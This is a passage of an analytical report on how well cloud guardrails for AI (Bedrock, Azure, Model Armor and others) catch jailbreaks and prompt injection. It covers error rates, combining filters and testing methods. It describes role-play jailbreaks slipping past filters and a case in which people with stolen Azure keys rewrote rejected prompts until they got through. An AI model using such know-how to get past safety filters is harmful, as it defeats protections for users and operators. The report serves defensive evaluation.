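| Kang and colleagues, 2025 | Bedrock, Azure | Each service's own yes-or-no result | Over 100,000 items in eight fields, half of them harmful | F1 score, recall |
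| Tasawong and colleagues, December 2025 | Azure, Model Armor | All thresholds | 21,640 items in eight languages | AUPRC, explained below |
| Sendín, June 2026 | Bedrock, Azure, Model Armor | Default or close to it | About 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful | Precision, recall, F1 score |

All five tests have some commercial connection. Palo Alto Networks sells protection for AI systems and advertises it beside the results, so a finding that the platforms' filters leave gaps suits its business. Wavestone is a consultancy. Sendín's employer, ML6, builds AI systems for companies, and Sendín has worked with Cisco, whose product came first in the Dutch test. Virtue AI, an AI security company, employs some of Kang's co-authors and helped fund their study. The Southeast Asian study lists Google among its affiliations and includes Google's Model Armor.

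None of this proves bias, but Unit 42 did not name the platforms it compared, so nobody else can repeat its comparison. Kang and colleagues published their data and code, which lets anyone rerun their test.

### Jailbreaks on three unnamed platforms

Unit 42 sent the same 1,123 prompts to each platform, with all the safety filters on and the same underlying model. The malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and human reviewers had confirmed that each had worked as a jailbreak. The harmless prompts included general knowledge questions, maths problems and requests to review code. Some contained words such as "kill" in an innocent sense.

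| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious prompts blocked by the input filter, of 123 | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter, of 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 6 (0.6%) | 131 (13.1%) |
| Harmful answers blocked by the output filter, of 14 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance, but it blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Most customers would be better off with Platform 2. However, 120 of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked were maths questions or code reviews. A bank's assistant would receive few of either, so Platform 3's false positive rate there could be much lower than 13.1%.

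For the last row, Unit 42 turned off the input filters so that all 123 malicious prompts reached the model. The model refused 109 of them, almost as many as the two better input filters blocked. That left 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. Platform 2 missed one, Platform 1 missed five and Platform 3 missed six. Fourteen cases are too few to rank the output filters reliably, but the test shows how much of the protection came from the model. A customer using a model that refused fewer malicious prompts would depend more on the same filters.

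The study's figures for Platform 1 don't add up. Of 123 malicious prompts, it counts 65 as blocked and 51 as missed, which leaves seven unexplained. It may also not have tested every platform at its strictest setting. Unit 42 says it did, and gives the example of choosing "low" when a platform offered low, medium and high. But if Bedrock was one of the platforms and the testers followed their own example, they used its most lenient filter strength, which is Low. This can't be checked because the study doesn't name the platforms.

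### Default settings in two tests

Wavestone and Sendín both used settings at or near the default, but they reached very different conclusions about Bedrock and Azure. Both report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter scores 100% only if it catches every harmful item and flags nothing else.

In Wavestone's test, all three cloud services scored above 80%. Azure Content Safety never flagged a legitimate prompt, and Bedrock was the best at blocking malicious ones. Wavestone therefore suggests Azure where users' convenience matters most and Bedrock for critical uses.

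Azure had no false positives, so its precision was 100% and it could get an F1 score above 80% even while missing almost a third of the malicious prompts. Two of the non-cloud products in the same test, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, flagged every prompt. A filter that does this is useless, but it still gets an F1 score of 50% when a third of the prompts are malicious, as they were in this test.

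Wavestone also ran an automated attack tool, Promptfoo, against the three cloud services, and each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attack prompts. Even at their lowest sensitivity, Bedrock and Model Armor blocked more of these prompts than Azure did. This result doesn't measure false positives. When Wavestone raised the sensitivity of Bedrock and Model Armor, both services caught more malicious prompts but also blocked more harmless ones.

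Sendín's Dutch prompts mostly covered security issues, such as prompt injection and attempts to get around a company's policies. ML6 wrote them with help from Dutch-speaking engineers, drawing on its experience testing AI systems. The Azure result combines Content Safety with Prompt Shields.

| | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AWS | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 45.3% |
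| Azure | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 70.0% |
| Google | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| Cisco | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 84.5% |

AWS missed two-thirds of the attacks. Google and Cisco caught almost the same share as each other, so Cisco's F1 score is higher because it had fewer false positives. A bank choosing between the services would learn more from the first two columns than from the F1 score in the last, because F1 doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is.

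Language could explain part of AWS's result. Bedrock's Classic tier doesn't support Dutch, and Sendín doesn't say whether ML6 used Classic or Standard. If it used Classic, the test measured the filter in an unsupported language, so the result would be a useful warning to Dutch companies that keep this older tier but a poor guide to Bedrock in general.

Dutch also causes false positives. Sendín gives the example of "hoe", which means "how" in Dutch but could trigger a filter that reads it as English. Swearing is another problem, because someone who has just had an accident may swear while making an insurance claim. According to Sendín, most of the products coped reasonably well with explicit attacks, and the hard cases depended on context.

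### Rules from finance, law and other fields

A company may care more about its industry's rules than about hate speech. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents, from social media rules to guidance for lawyers, and extracted over 1,000 specific rules. They had language models write texts that broke each rule, and made small edits to produce safe versions on the same subject. In finance, for instance, a filter had to distinguish a request to help with insider trading from a harmless question about it.

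The table gives F1 scores, with recall in brackets, for some of the fields. Granite Guardian, an open detector from IBM, did well in the test.

| Field | Bedrock | Azure | Granite Guardian (3B) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance | 64 (53) | 0 (0) | 90 (86) |
| Law | 46 (33) | 0.6 (0.3) | 80 (74) |
| Code generation | 44 (37) | 0.3 (0.1) | 64 (55) |
| Cybersecurity | 80 (80) | 3 (2) | 85 (90) |
| Social media messages | 39 (28) | 20 (13) | 71 (82) |

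Across all the fields, Azure's F1 score ranged from 0 to 20.7 and Bedrock's from 28.3 to 80.2. Azure's zero was for finance. A polite request for help with money laundering, for example, fits none of Azure's four harm categories, while Bedrock has a category for misconduct, which probably helped it. The scores suggest that banks can't rely on general-purpose filters to enforce financial rules, but they don't measure how well Azure detects the content it was designed to find.

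Results also varied widely within a single field. On YouTube's rules, F1 scores ranged across categories from 6 to 81 for Bedrock and from 3 to 62 for Azure, so an average would hide the categories in which a filter finds almost nothing.

The test is deliberately hard because each safe text closely resembles an unsafe one. In ordinary traffic, many messages are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. But language models wrote the test's texts, and real users may break the same rules in ways those texts don't cover.

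### Southeast Asian languages

Tasawong and colleagues tested filters in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Each text also has an English version, so the researchers could separate the effect of the language from that of the subject. Google Cloud does not include any of the seven languages among those in which it says it has tested Model Armor.

Their metric is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots a detector's precision against its recall at every threshold. A perfect detector scores 100. The advantage is that the score doesn't depend on the threshold a customer chooses. For the same reason, a score of 72.5 does not mean that the filter caught 72.5% of harmful prompts.

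| Prompts | Model Armor, English | Model Armor, local languages | Azure, English | Azure, local languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General safety subjects | 79.1 | 72.5 | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Local subjects, written by native speakers | 86.6 | 75.6 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Requests for culturally harmful content | 40.1 | 33.8 | 37.6 | 30.2 |

Each service scored 5 to 11 points lower in the local languages than in English. The drop in the last row is much larger and affects English too. The prompts in that row ask for things such as an article encouraging people to break a local taboo, so detecting them requires knowledge of the taboo as well as the language.

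Some of that drop probably comes from how the researchers classified the prompts. People disagreed about many of them, and the researchers labelled those without a clear majority "sensitive". Since the filters only classify content as safe or harmful, the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe. This left fewer harmful prompts, which lowers AUPRC even for a detector that guesses at random. When the researchers tested filters on the models' responses, they counted sensitive items as harmful. Model Armor's English score for responses was then slightly higher on cultural content (69.4) than on general subjects (67.2).

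GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 65.2 on the same culturally harmful prompts in English, well above either cloud service. The labels therefore don't fully explain the services' results.

*Lost in Localization* (2025) found similarly uneven results in Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore. Bedrock's F1 score was 71 for hateful content but only 30 for insults, so a company would need to check each category separately to judge how well Bedrock works in Singlish.

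### Why the scores conflict

Some published results seem to contradict each other directly. The table adds one result from each of three other studies. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) compared security tools, while *Safety-Flag* (2026) and *TRACE* (2026) tested open detectors, which anyone can download.

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
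| How well does Bedrock catch attacks? | Best of the cloud services (Wavestone) | Worst of four products (Sendín) |
| Does Azure flag harmless prompts? | Never (Wavestone) | 10.9% of them (Sendín) |
| Is Bedrock or Azure better? | Bedrock, in every field (Kang and colleagues) | Azure, by F1 score (Sendín) |
| Is LLM Guard any good? | One of the two best tools (Palit and Woods) | It passed every prompt (Wavestone) |
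| What is ShieldGemma's main fault? | It misses half the harmful items (*Safety-Flag*) | It flags too many safe ones (*TRACE*) |

The tests often covered different harms. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the prompt injections in a test for agents, with a false positive rate of about 10% in both cases. *SoK* (2025) found that guardrails built to stop jailbreaks were only modestly able to filter out prompt injections. A high score for jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will protect an assistant that reads strangers' emails, which may contain prompt injections.

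Scores depend on the mix of attacks, even when the type of harm is the same. Detectors will score higher on a test made up mostly of well-known jailbreaks than on one with newer attacks, and a detector's developers may have trained it on the same public collection of attacks that the tester uses. Deliberately altered attacks also lower detection rates.

Results also differ because the tests used different thresholds. Unit 42 used what it took to be the strictest settings, while Wavestone and ML6 used defaults. "Default" is imprecise, because Bedrock and Model Armor customers have to choose their filters when they create a guardrail. Tasawong and colleagues found that two open detectors had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1, although testers commonly use 0.5. The same detector could therefore look mediocre in one study and good in another.

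Still, thresholds can't explain every gap. *Safety-Flag* scored four open detectors on the same items with the same labels.

| Detector | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 50% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 35% | 5% |
| Aegis (7B) | 17% | 19% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 11% | 13% |

ShieldGemma and WildGuard have different trade-offs, so the better choice between them depends on the application. WildGuard did better than Aegis on both measures for these items at the settings used.

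Results can also depend on which part of the exchange is tested. In *TRACE*, the open detector PolyGuard-8B missed about 10% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones. But its F1 score was 30% when it judged the models' final responses, and 15% when it judged the reasoning that came before them. A bank that bought an output filter because it did well on prompts could find that it works poorly on responses.

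Cloud providers can change their detectors after a test. Unit 42 finished its tests before AWS introduced the Standard tier, and Sendín published before Google Cloud released version 4 of Model Armor's filters. *BELLS-O* (2026) gives dated versions for several of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it covers, but lists Azure only as "Azure AI Content Safety: analyze-text". That label identifies Azure's text analysis, which is separate from Prompt Shields, but gives no version, so anyone repeating the test later could not be sure of getting the same detector.

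Finally, the testers disagree about what counts as harmful. Four people labelled each of Tasawong and colleagues' requests for culturally harmful content, and they often disagreed. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others unsafe. Kang and colleagues instead labelled a text harmful if they had asked a language model to break a rule in it. In both cases, a filter can be marked wrong for a judgment that a reasonable person would share.

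The two results for ShieldGemma are the hardest to reconcile. It is an open model, so automatic updates by a cloud provider can't explain the difference. The tests used different material and may also have used different thresholds or instructions. Coming first in one comparison isn't a good enough reason for a company to choose a filter.

The available comparisons also leave out some products. Palit and Woods identified 13 security tools but could evaluate only seven, because the owners of several closed products didn't take part. Anyone with an account can test the big cloud services, so they appear in comparisons more often than products whose makers control access. A product may therefore be missing from a ranking for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

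### One hundred attacks in a million messages

Harmful items made up 37% of Sendín's prompts and half of Kang's. Attacks would be far rarer among messages to a bank's assistant, because customers mostly ask about cards and opening hours. If the assistant received a million messages, including 100 attacks, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would catch 90 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 legitimate messages.

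| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 90 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless messages, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are for real attacks. If the bank's staff spent two minutes on each alert, they would need about 336 hours to find the 90 attacks. If the filter blocked flagged messages automatically, it would refuse the 9,999 harmless ones.

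The published rates lead to similar results. The next table applies some of them to the same million messages.

| Filter | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless messages flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unit 42's Platform 1 | 53 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Unit 42's Platform 2 | 91 | 6,000 | 1.5% |
| Unit 42's Platform 3 | 92 | 131,000 | 0.07% |
| AWS in Sendín's test | 33 | 69,000 | 0.05% |
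| Google in Sendín's test | 85 | 155,000 | 0.05% |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since ML6 deliberately included ambiguous prompts and ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false positives. The figure for Platform 1 is also very uncertain because it comes from a single blocked prompt in 1,000, a result statistically compatible with about 25 to 5,600 false alarms in the million messages.

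At a detection rate of 90%, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000, for even half of the alerts to be real. A test with 1,000 harmless prompts is too small to confirm such a low rate, and even a perfect score would not rule out thousands of false alarms.

The bank therefore has a strong incentive to choose a more lenient threshold. Suppose this lowers the detection rate to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%.

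| | Stricter threshold | More lenient threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks caught | 90 | 70 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Alerts that are real | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Staff time at two minutes an alert | 336 hours | 36 hours |

Almost everything the bank can easily see has improved. Staff have less to review, and fewer customers complain about blocked messages. But 20 more attacks get through, and the bank may not notice them because successful attackers have no reason to complain.

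Detectors may also err toward missing harmful content. Kang and colleagues tested 19 filters on social media rules. On average, 70% of the content the filters flagged was harmful (precision), but they caught only 48% of the harmful content (recall).

The lenient threshold avoids 8,999 false alarms but misses 20 more attacks, which is about 450 false alarms avoided for each additional missed attack. The stricter threshold is better for the bank if a missed attack does more than about 450 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true for an agent that can transfer money, but probably isn't for an assistant that gives out opening hours.

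### Combining two filters

A bank might add a second filter to avoid this choice, but how much that helps depends on how often both filters miss the same attacks. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, the two together would miss 1% (10% of 10%). Independent means that the second filter is just as likely to catch an attack the first one missed as any other attack.

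Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. The combined result depends on how many of those 100 the second filter also misses.

| How the errors are related | Missed by both filters | Combined miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 10 | 1% |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 50 | 5% |
| Both miss the same attacks | 100 | 10% |

Each filter has a detection rate of 90% in all three rows, so their separate scores aren't enough to tell which row applies. Filters may share weaknesses if their developers used similar training data, or if neither works well in a particular language. In the extreme case, both filters use the same classifier, as Azure AI Content Safety and Foundry's guardrails do.

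Unit 42's results offer some evidence that the three platforms' input filters share weaknesses. Most of the malicious prompts that each filter missed were role-play scenarios: 42 of 51 on Platform 1, 10 of 11 on Platform 2 and seven of nine on Platform 3. This pattern is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 123 malicious prompts were role-play. At least one prompt got past all three filters. If their errors were independent, the average would be about a third of a prompt, so the overlap is suggestive but could be chance.

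The same study gives a more encouraging result for combining a filter with the model's own refusals. When all 123 malicious prompts reached the model, it gave harmful answers to 14 (11%). Platform 1's input filter missed 51 of the prompts, and five of those (about 10%) led to harmful content. Prompts that got past the filter were therefore no more likely than the others to get past the model's refusals, which is roughly what would happen if the two failed independently. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that a separate filter and a model's safety training would have different weaknesses.

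A second filter also adds false positives. If either filter can block a message and each has a false positive rate of 1%, together they wrongly block up to 2% of harmless messages. In the bank's example, the two filters could wrongly block almost 20,000 messages instead of 10,000.

The bank could instead block a message only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors were independent, this would catch 81 of the 100 attacks and block only about 100 harmless messages, so 45% of the blocks would be correct. That is a much better balance than a single filter achieves, but it also depends on the errors being independent. If both filters wrongly flag the same harmless messages, such as questions containing code, requiring agreement will remove few of the false positives.

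The most useful figures for choosing a second filter are its detection rate on attacks the first filter missed and its false positive rate on messages the first filter passed. A high overall score matters less, since a filter that catches only 60% of all attacks could be the better addition if it catches the ones the first filter misses.

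## Evidence from guardrails in use

Comparative tests measure filters that the tester has switched on and configured. Customers' own applications are harder to study because outsiders can't see the settings or the messages. Most evidence about them comes from scans and surveys by security companies, and from incidents that a provider chose to disclose.

### How many customers use guardrails

None of the reports described here gives the share of customers who enable a guardrail on Bedrock, Foundry or Model Armor, or the settings they choose. The cloud providers could collect these figures, since the settings are on their own platforms.

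An adoption figure could be misleading because Foundry assigns every model a guardrail by default. Nearly all its customers would count as users, including those who have never looked at the settings. A more useful figure would be the number of customers who have turned on the check for attacks in documents, which is off by default.

The available figures cover related matters. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of configuration data by Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, uses data from its customers in *State of Cloud Security* (2026) and *State of AI Engineering*. Woo's *2026 State of AI Security* (2026) summarises scans by Orca Security. TechInformed reports on a Cybersecurity Insiders survey published by the security company Check Point.

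| Study | Sample | Closest finding to guardrail use |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Hundreds of thousands of cloud environments, 2025 | 81% had managed AI services |
| Datadog, cloud security | Thousands of organisations, September 2026 | 16% (Azure) to 23% (Google Cloud) used cloud-hosted AI services |
| Datadog, AI engineering | Over 1,000 customers, to March 2026 | More than 70% used three or more models |
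| Orca | Over 1,200 organisations, second quarter of 2026 | 56% of those using AI had agent frameworks in production |
| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals, early 2026 | 17% had broadly deployed runtime controls |

The Check Point survey comes closest to measuring guardrail use. Its "runtime controls" include input validation, output filtering and rules on which tools an agent may use. The 17% could therefore include a company that wrote its own filters and exclude one that used Bedrock Guardrails on a single application. The survey also relied on staff's answers, which nobody checked against the companies' settings.

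Woo writes that most organisations with agents in production lack "formal safety controls", but gives no percentage and doesn't define the term. The figures from Wiz and Datadog differ widely, probably because they cover different customers and Wiz's category of AI services may be broader. All these companies sell security or monitoring products. Datadog acknowledges that its customers use cloud services more than most companies do.

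Azure creates long-lived access keys for its AI resources by default, and Datadog found that 97% of Azure organisations left this default unchanged. If customers treat guardrails the same way, most will leave Foundry's document check off. This is a guess, because the evidence concerns access keys, but it is a good reason for a bank to check its own guardrail settings.

### Stolen keys on Azure OpenAI

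Microsoft has disclosed a case in which outsiders used customers' API keys to send requests as those customers and got past the filters.

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team noticed someone using a customer's key to create sexualised images of celebrities, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the keys came from several customers, and the defendants had built software that let other people use them. Users generated thousands of harmful images. The filters rejected some prompts, so users rewrote them and shared the methods that worked.

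Microsoft sued the group in Virginia, in a case dated December 19, 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024). The complaint contains Microsoft's allegations, not a court's findings. Masada announced in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that a court order had allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it believed were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group had also resold access to the stolen accounts.

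| What failed | Who detected it | Who repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders obtained customers' keys | Microsoft | Microsoft revoked access and helped the customers improve their security |
| The filters missed some rewritten prompts | Microsoft | Microsoft strengthened the filters |

Microsoft's accounts differ on how the group got the keys. In May 2025, the company wrote that customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform. In its complaint, however, Microsoft said it didn't know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys. It added that thieves can also take keys from secure systems during a data breach, so some of the affected customers may not have been careless.

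Someone with a stolen key can also bypass any protection in the customer's own application. If the bank's code sends each message to a separate guardrail service before it calls the model, an attacker with the bank's model key can skip that check by calling the model directly. Filters that the platform itself applies still work, which is a reason to attach a guardrail to the model or enforce one across the organisation.

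Exposed keys are common. Woo reports that Orca found 29.5% of organisations using AI kept at least one AI credential in an insecure place. Datadog found long-lived Gemini keys at nearly half the organisations that use Gemini, and long-lived Bedrock keys at 17% of those that use Bedrock. A long-lived key isn't necessarily exposed, but a thief can use it for longer. Microsoft and Datadog recommend that applications in production authenticate through managed accounts instead, and Datadog also favours short-lived credentials.

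Permissions affect how much damage an attacker can do. Tenable, another security company, found that at 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services could take on roles with excessive permissions. An attacker who took control of an agent with such a role could use it to reach systems the agent didn't need for its work.

Surveys also count incidents, but rarely include how they happened. In the Check Point survey, 54% of organisations had confirmed at least one AI-related security incident, and another 24% suspected one but lacked the data to confirm it, according to TechInformed. These percentages don't measure how often guardrails fail, because they include incidents that a guardrail on the company's own assistant couldn't have stopped, such as employees' use of unapproved AI tools and phishing messages written with AI.

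### Why customers don't know the error rates

A missed attack doesn't trigger an alert. In the earlier example of a million messages, the ten attacks that the filter missed are somewhere among the 989,911 messages that passed.

About one in 99,000 of those messages is a missed attack, so staff who read a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Reading 99,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take about 825 hours, and staff might still overlook a politely worded injected instruction.

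False positives are easier to find, but someone still has to read the flagged messages, and some users rephrase a wrongly blocked question or give up instead of complaining.

Privacy rules may prevent the bank from reading messages at all. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) point out in *CorrectGuard* that the major AI platforms let customers choose not to store messages or to restrict who can read them. A company that uses these options can count its guardrail's decisions but can't check whether they were right.

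The provider may not be able to check either. According to the complaint, Microsoft stored Azure OpenAI prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but its reviewers could read only those that its monitoring system had flagged. Reviewers would not see an attack that the system missed. Microsoft stored no prompts for customers approved to turn off monitoring.

Error rates also change as the provider updates its detectors, customers start asking about new products and attackers learn which prompts get through.

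### CorrectGuard

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested a way to find a guardrail's mistakes without people reading the messages. A second model, called a correctness model, receives a message and the guardrail's decision to flag or pass it, then classifies that decision as right or wrong. It needs no access to the guardrail's inner workings, so a customer could in principle use it to check a cloud provider's detector.

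The researchers used about 46,500 items from 13 public datasets, which cover harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract information and ordinary requests. They ran every item through a guardrail and recorded whether its decision matched the item's label. They then prepared the correctness model with 12 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on each dataset. The test dataset stands in for a company's private messages, which the correctness model has never seen.

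The study tested two levels of privacy. At the first level, people can't read the messages but a model can. The best results came from GPT-5.4, given instructions and ten labelled examples. At the second level, models can't read the text either. Software removes personal data from each message, converts the message into a fingerprint of 3,072 ones and zeros, and adds random noise. A small model then works from the fingerprint alone.

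The table shows the percentage of decisions that each approach judged correctly, averaged across the datasets. The first column of figures is the guardrail's own accuracy, which is also the score an approach would get by trusting every decision. For GPT-5.4, the table gives the best of three versions.

| Guardrail | Trust every decision | GPT-5.4 reads the text | Fingerprint only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
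| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% | 72% |

GPT-5.4 found many of the guardrails' mistakes, but the fingerprints helped little and made the result for Qwen3Guard slightly worse. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 25 percentage points for both levels of privacy, but that gain appears only in the version where GPT-5.4 read the text. A bank that isn't allowed to send its customers' messages to another model couldn't use that version.

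The gains also varied by dataset. For Granite Guardian, two versions of the GPT-5.4 approach improved results on 11 of the 13 datasets. OpenOrca, the collection of ordinary requests, was one of the two without an improvement. This is discouraging for a bank, whose traffic would consist mostly of ordinary requests, but it may only mean that the guardrail made few mistakes on OpenOrca for GPT-5.4 to find.

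The researchers also trained smaller models that return a probability instead of a verdict. On average, even the best of these probabilities were about 20 percentage points from the true accuracy. The bank therefore couldn't average them to estimate its guardrail's error rate.

The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions from most to least trustworthy. Suppose a company automatically accepts the most trustworthy decisions and wants at most 10% of those to be wrong. With the best model for each guardrail, it could accept 24% to 36% of all decisions and would have to check the rest another way. With fingerprints, it could accept 14% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and less than 2% for the other two guardrails.

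Ranking could still save the bank a lot of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correctness model flags as doubtful 70% of the filter's wrong decisions and 5% of its right ones. Among the messages that passed the filter, it would flag about 49,500, including seven of the ten missed attacks. About one in 7,000 flagged messages would be an attack, compared with one in 99,000 of all the messages that passed. The bank could send the flagged messages to a slower and more accurate detector, which is how the researchers suggest using the method.

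Nobody has yet shown that correctness models would work on a cloud guardrail. The researchers instead tested three downloadable guardrails, which missed roughly half of the harmful items on average. The models generally helped less with the more accurate guardrails, so they might add little to a good commercial detector.

### How a customer can test its guardrail

The bank can get more direct evidence by testing its guardrail on messages it is allowed to read. Microsoft's code of conduct, as the complaint describes it, requires customers to test their applications thoroughly. But TechInformed reports that 56% of organisations in the Check Point survey had no formal security testing for their generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally.

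The bank needs a set of harmless messages and a set of attacks. The harmless set should resemble the bank's real traffic, including the languages its customers use. It could contain real questions that customers have agreed to share, with personal details removed, or questions written by branch staff. The bank should add difficult cases, such as a fraud report that quotes a threat, and count these separately so they don't distort the overall false positive rate.

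The attack set should include published jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and documents, and attempts specific to the bank, such as asking for another customer's balance. Two people should label the messages independently and settle their disagreements before the test. The bank should hold back part of each set until it has chosen its thresholds, because thresholds chosen to suit the test messages might work poorly on others.

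The messages should go through the whole application, because the provider's test window won't reveal a missing input tag or code that doesn't act on a verdict. For each attack, the bank should record whether the filter flagged it and whether the application stopped it. An agent under test needs a dummy email tool so that a missed attack can't make the agent email a real address.

According to the complaint, Azure OpenAI by default held back streamed text until the filters had checked it, but customers could choose to show the text immediately and check it afterwards. A test in one mode doesn't cover the other, so if the assistant shows text immediately, the test should too.

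The bank should also test what happens when a guardrail check doesn't complete. Datadog found that 2% of its customers' model calls failed in March 2026, and almost a third of those failures came from exceeding a rate limit. Datadog measured model calls, not guardrail checks, but guardrail services have quotas too. The bank can simulate a quota error in a test system and see whether the message still reaches the model.

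Next, the bank can run the filters on real traffic for a few weeks in reporting mode, if the provider allows it. Attacks still reach the model in this mode, so the bank should start with its own employees or keep an existing filter in place.

This trial can measure false positives even if nobody is allowed to read the messages. If the filter flags 20,000 of a million messages and only about 100 of the million are attacks, at least 99.5% of the flags must be wrong. The false positive rate is therefore close to the share of messages flagged, which is 2%. This method works only if the bank has good reason to believe attacks are rare.

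Once the filters are blocking messages, staff should regularly review a random sample of the blocked ones. A link below the refusal could let users report a mistake and agree to let the bank read that message. These users may not be typical, so the bank shouldn't use their reports to calculate an error rate. The reports can still reveal problems that the bank's test messages didn't cover.

The bank should also rerun the same messages as regression tests every week, and before it changes the model, the standing instructions or a threshold. It should compare the results message by message, because an update could fix five old mistakes and introduce five new ones without changing the total. Recording the date, the settings and any detector version with each result makes it easier to find the cause of a change in results.

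### How many attacks to test

If a filter catches every attack in a test, its real miss rate could still be above zero. Suppose it misses a share *p* of attacks and the bank tests *n* independent attacks. The chance that the filter catches all of them is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter misses 1% of attacks, its chance of catching all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect score on 300 attacks therefore lets the bank say, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attacks gives a quick estimate of this limit.

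| Attacks tested, with none missed | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Any miss raises the limit. With one miss in 300 attacks, it is about 1.6%, and with three misses it is about 2.6%.

The same calculation applies to false positives. To show that the filter wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of harmless messages, the bank would need to test about 3,000 representative harmless messages without a single flag. It can collect that many more easily than 3,000 different attacks.

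The attacks must also be independent, and in many test sets they are not. Suppose the bank takes ten jailbreaks and has a model write 30 versions of each. If the filter treats all versions of a jailbreak alike, the 300 prompts provide no more information than ten would. Blocking all 300 would then be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of attacks in the test. If only 50 of the 300 attacks are instructions hidden in documents, a guardrail could catch all 50 and still have a true miss rate of almost 6% for that type. A bank whose agent reads strangers' emails would need to test about 300 hidden instructions, with no misses, to lower the limit for that type to 1%.

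Even a large and varied test can't predict how the filter will perform against someone who keeps trying. The people using the stolen Azure keys rewrote their prompts after the filters rejected them. If each of 100 attempts has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An attacker who learns from each rejection could do better.
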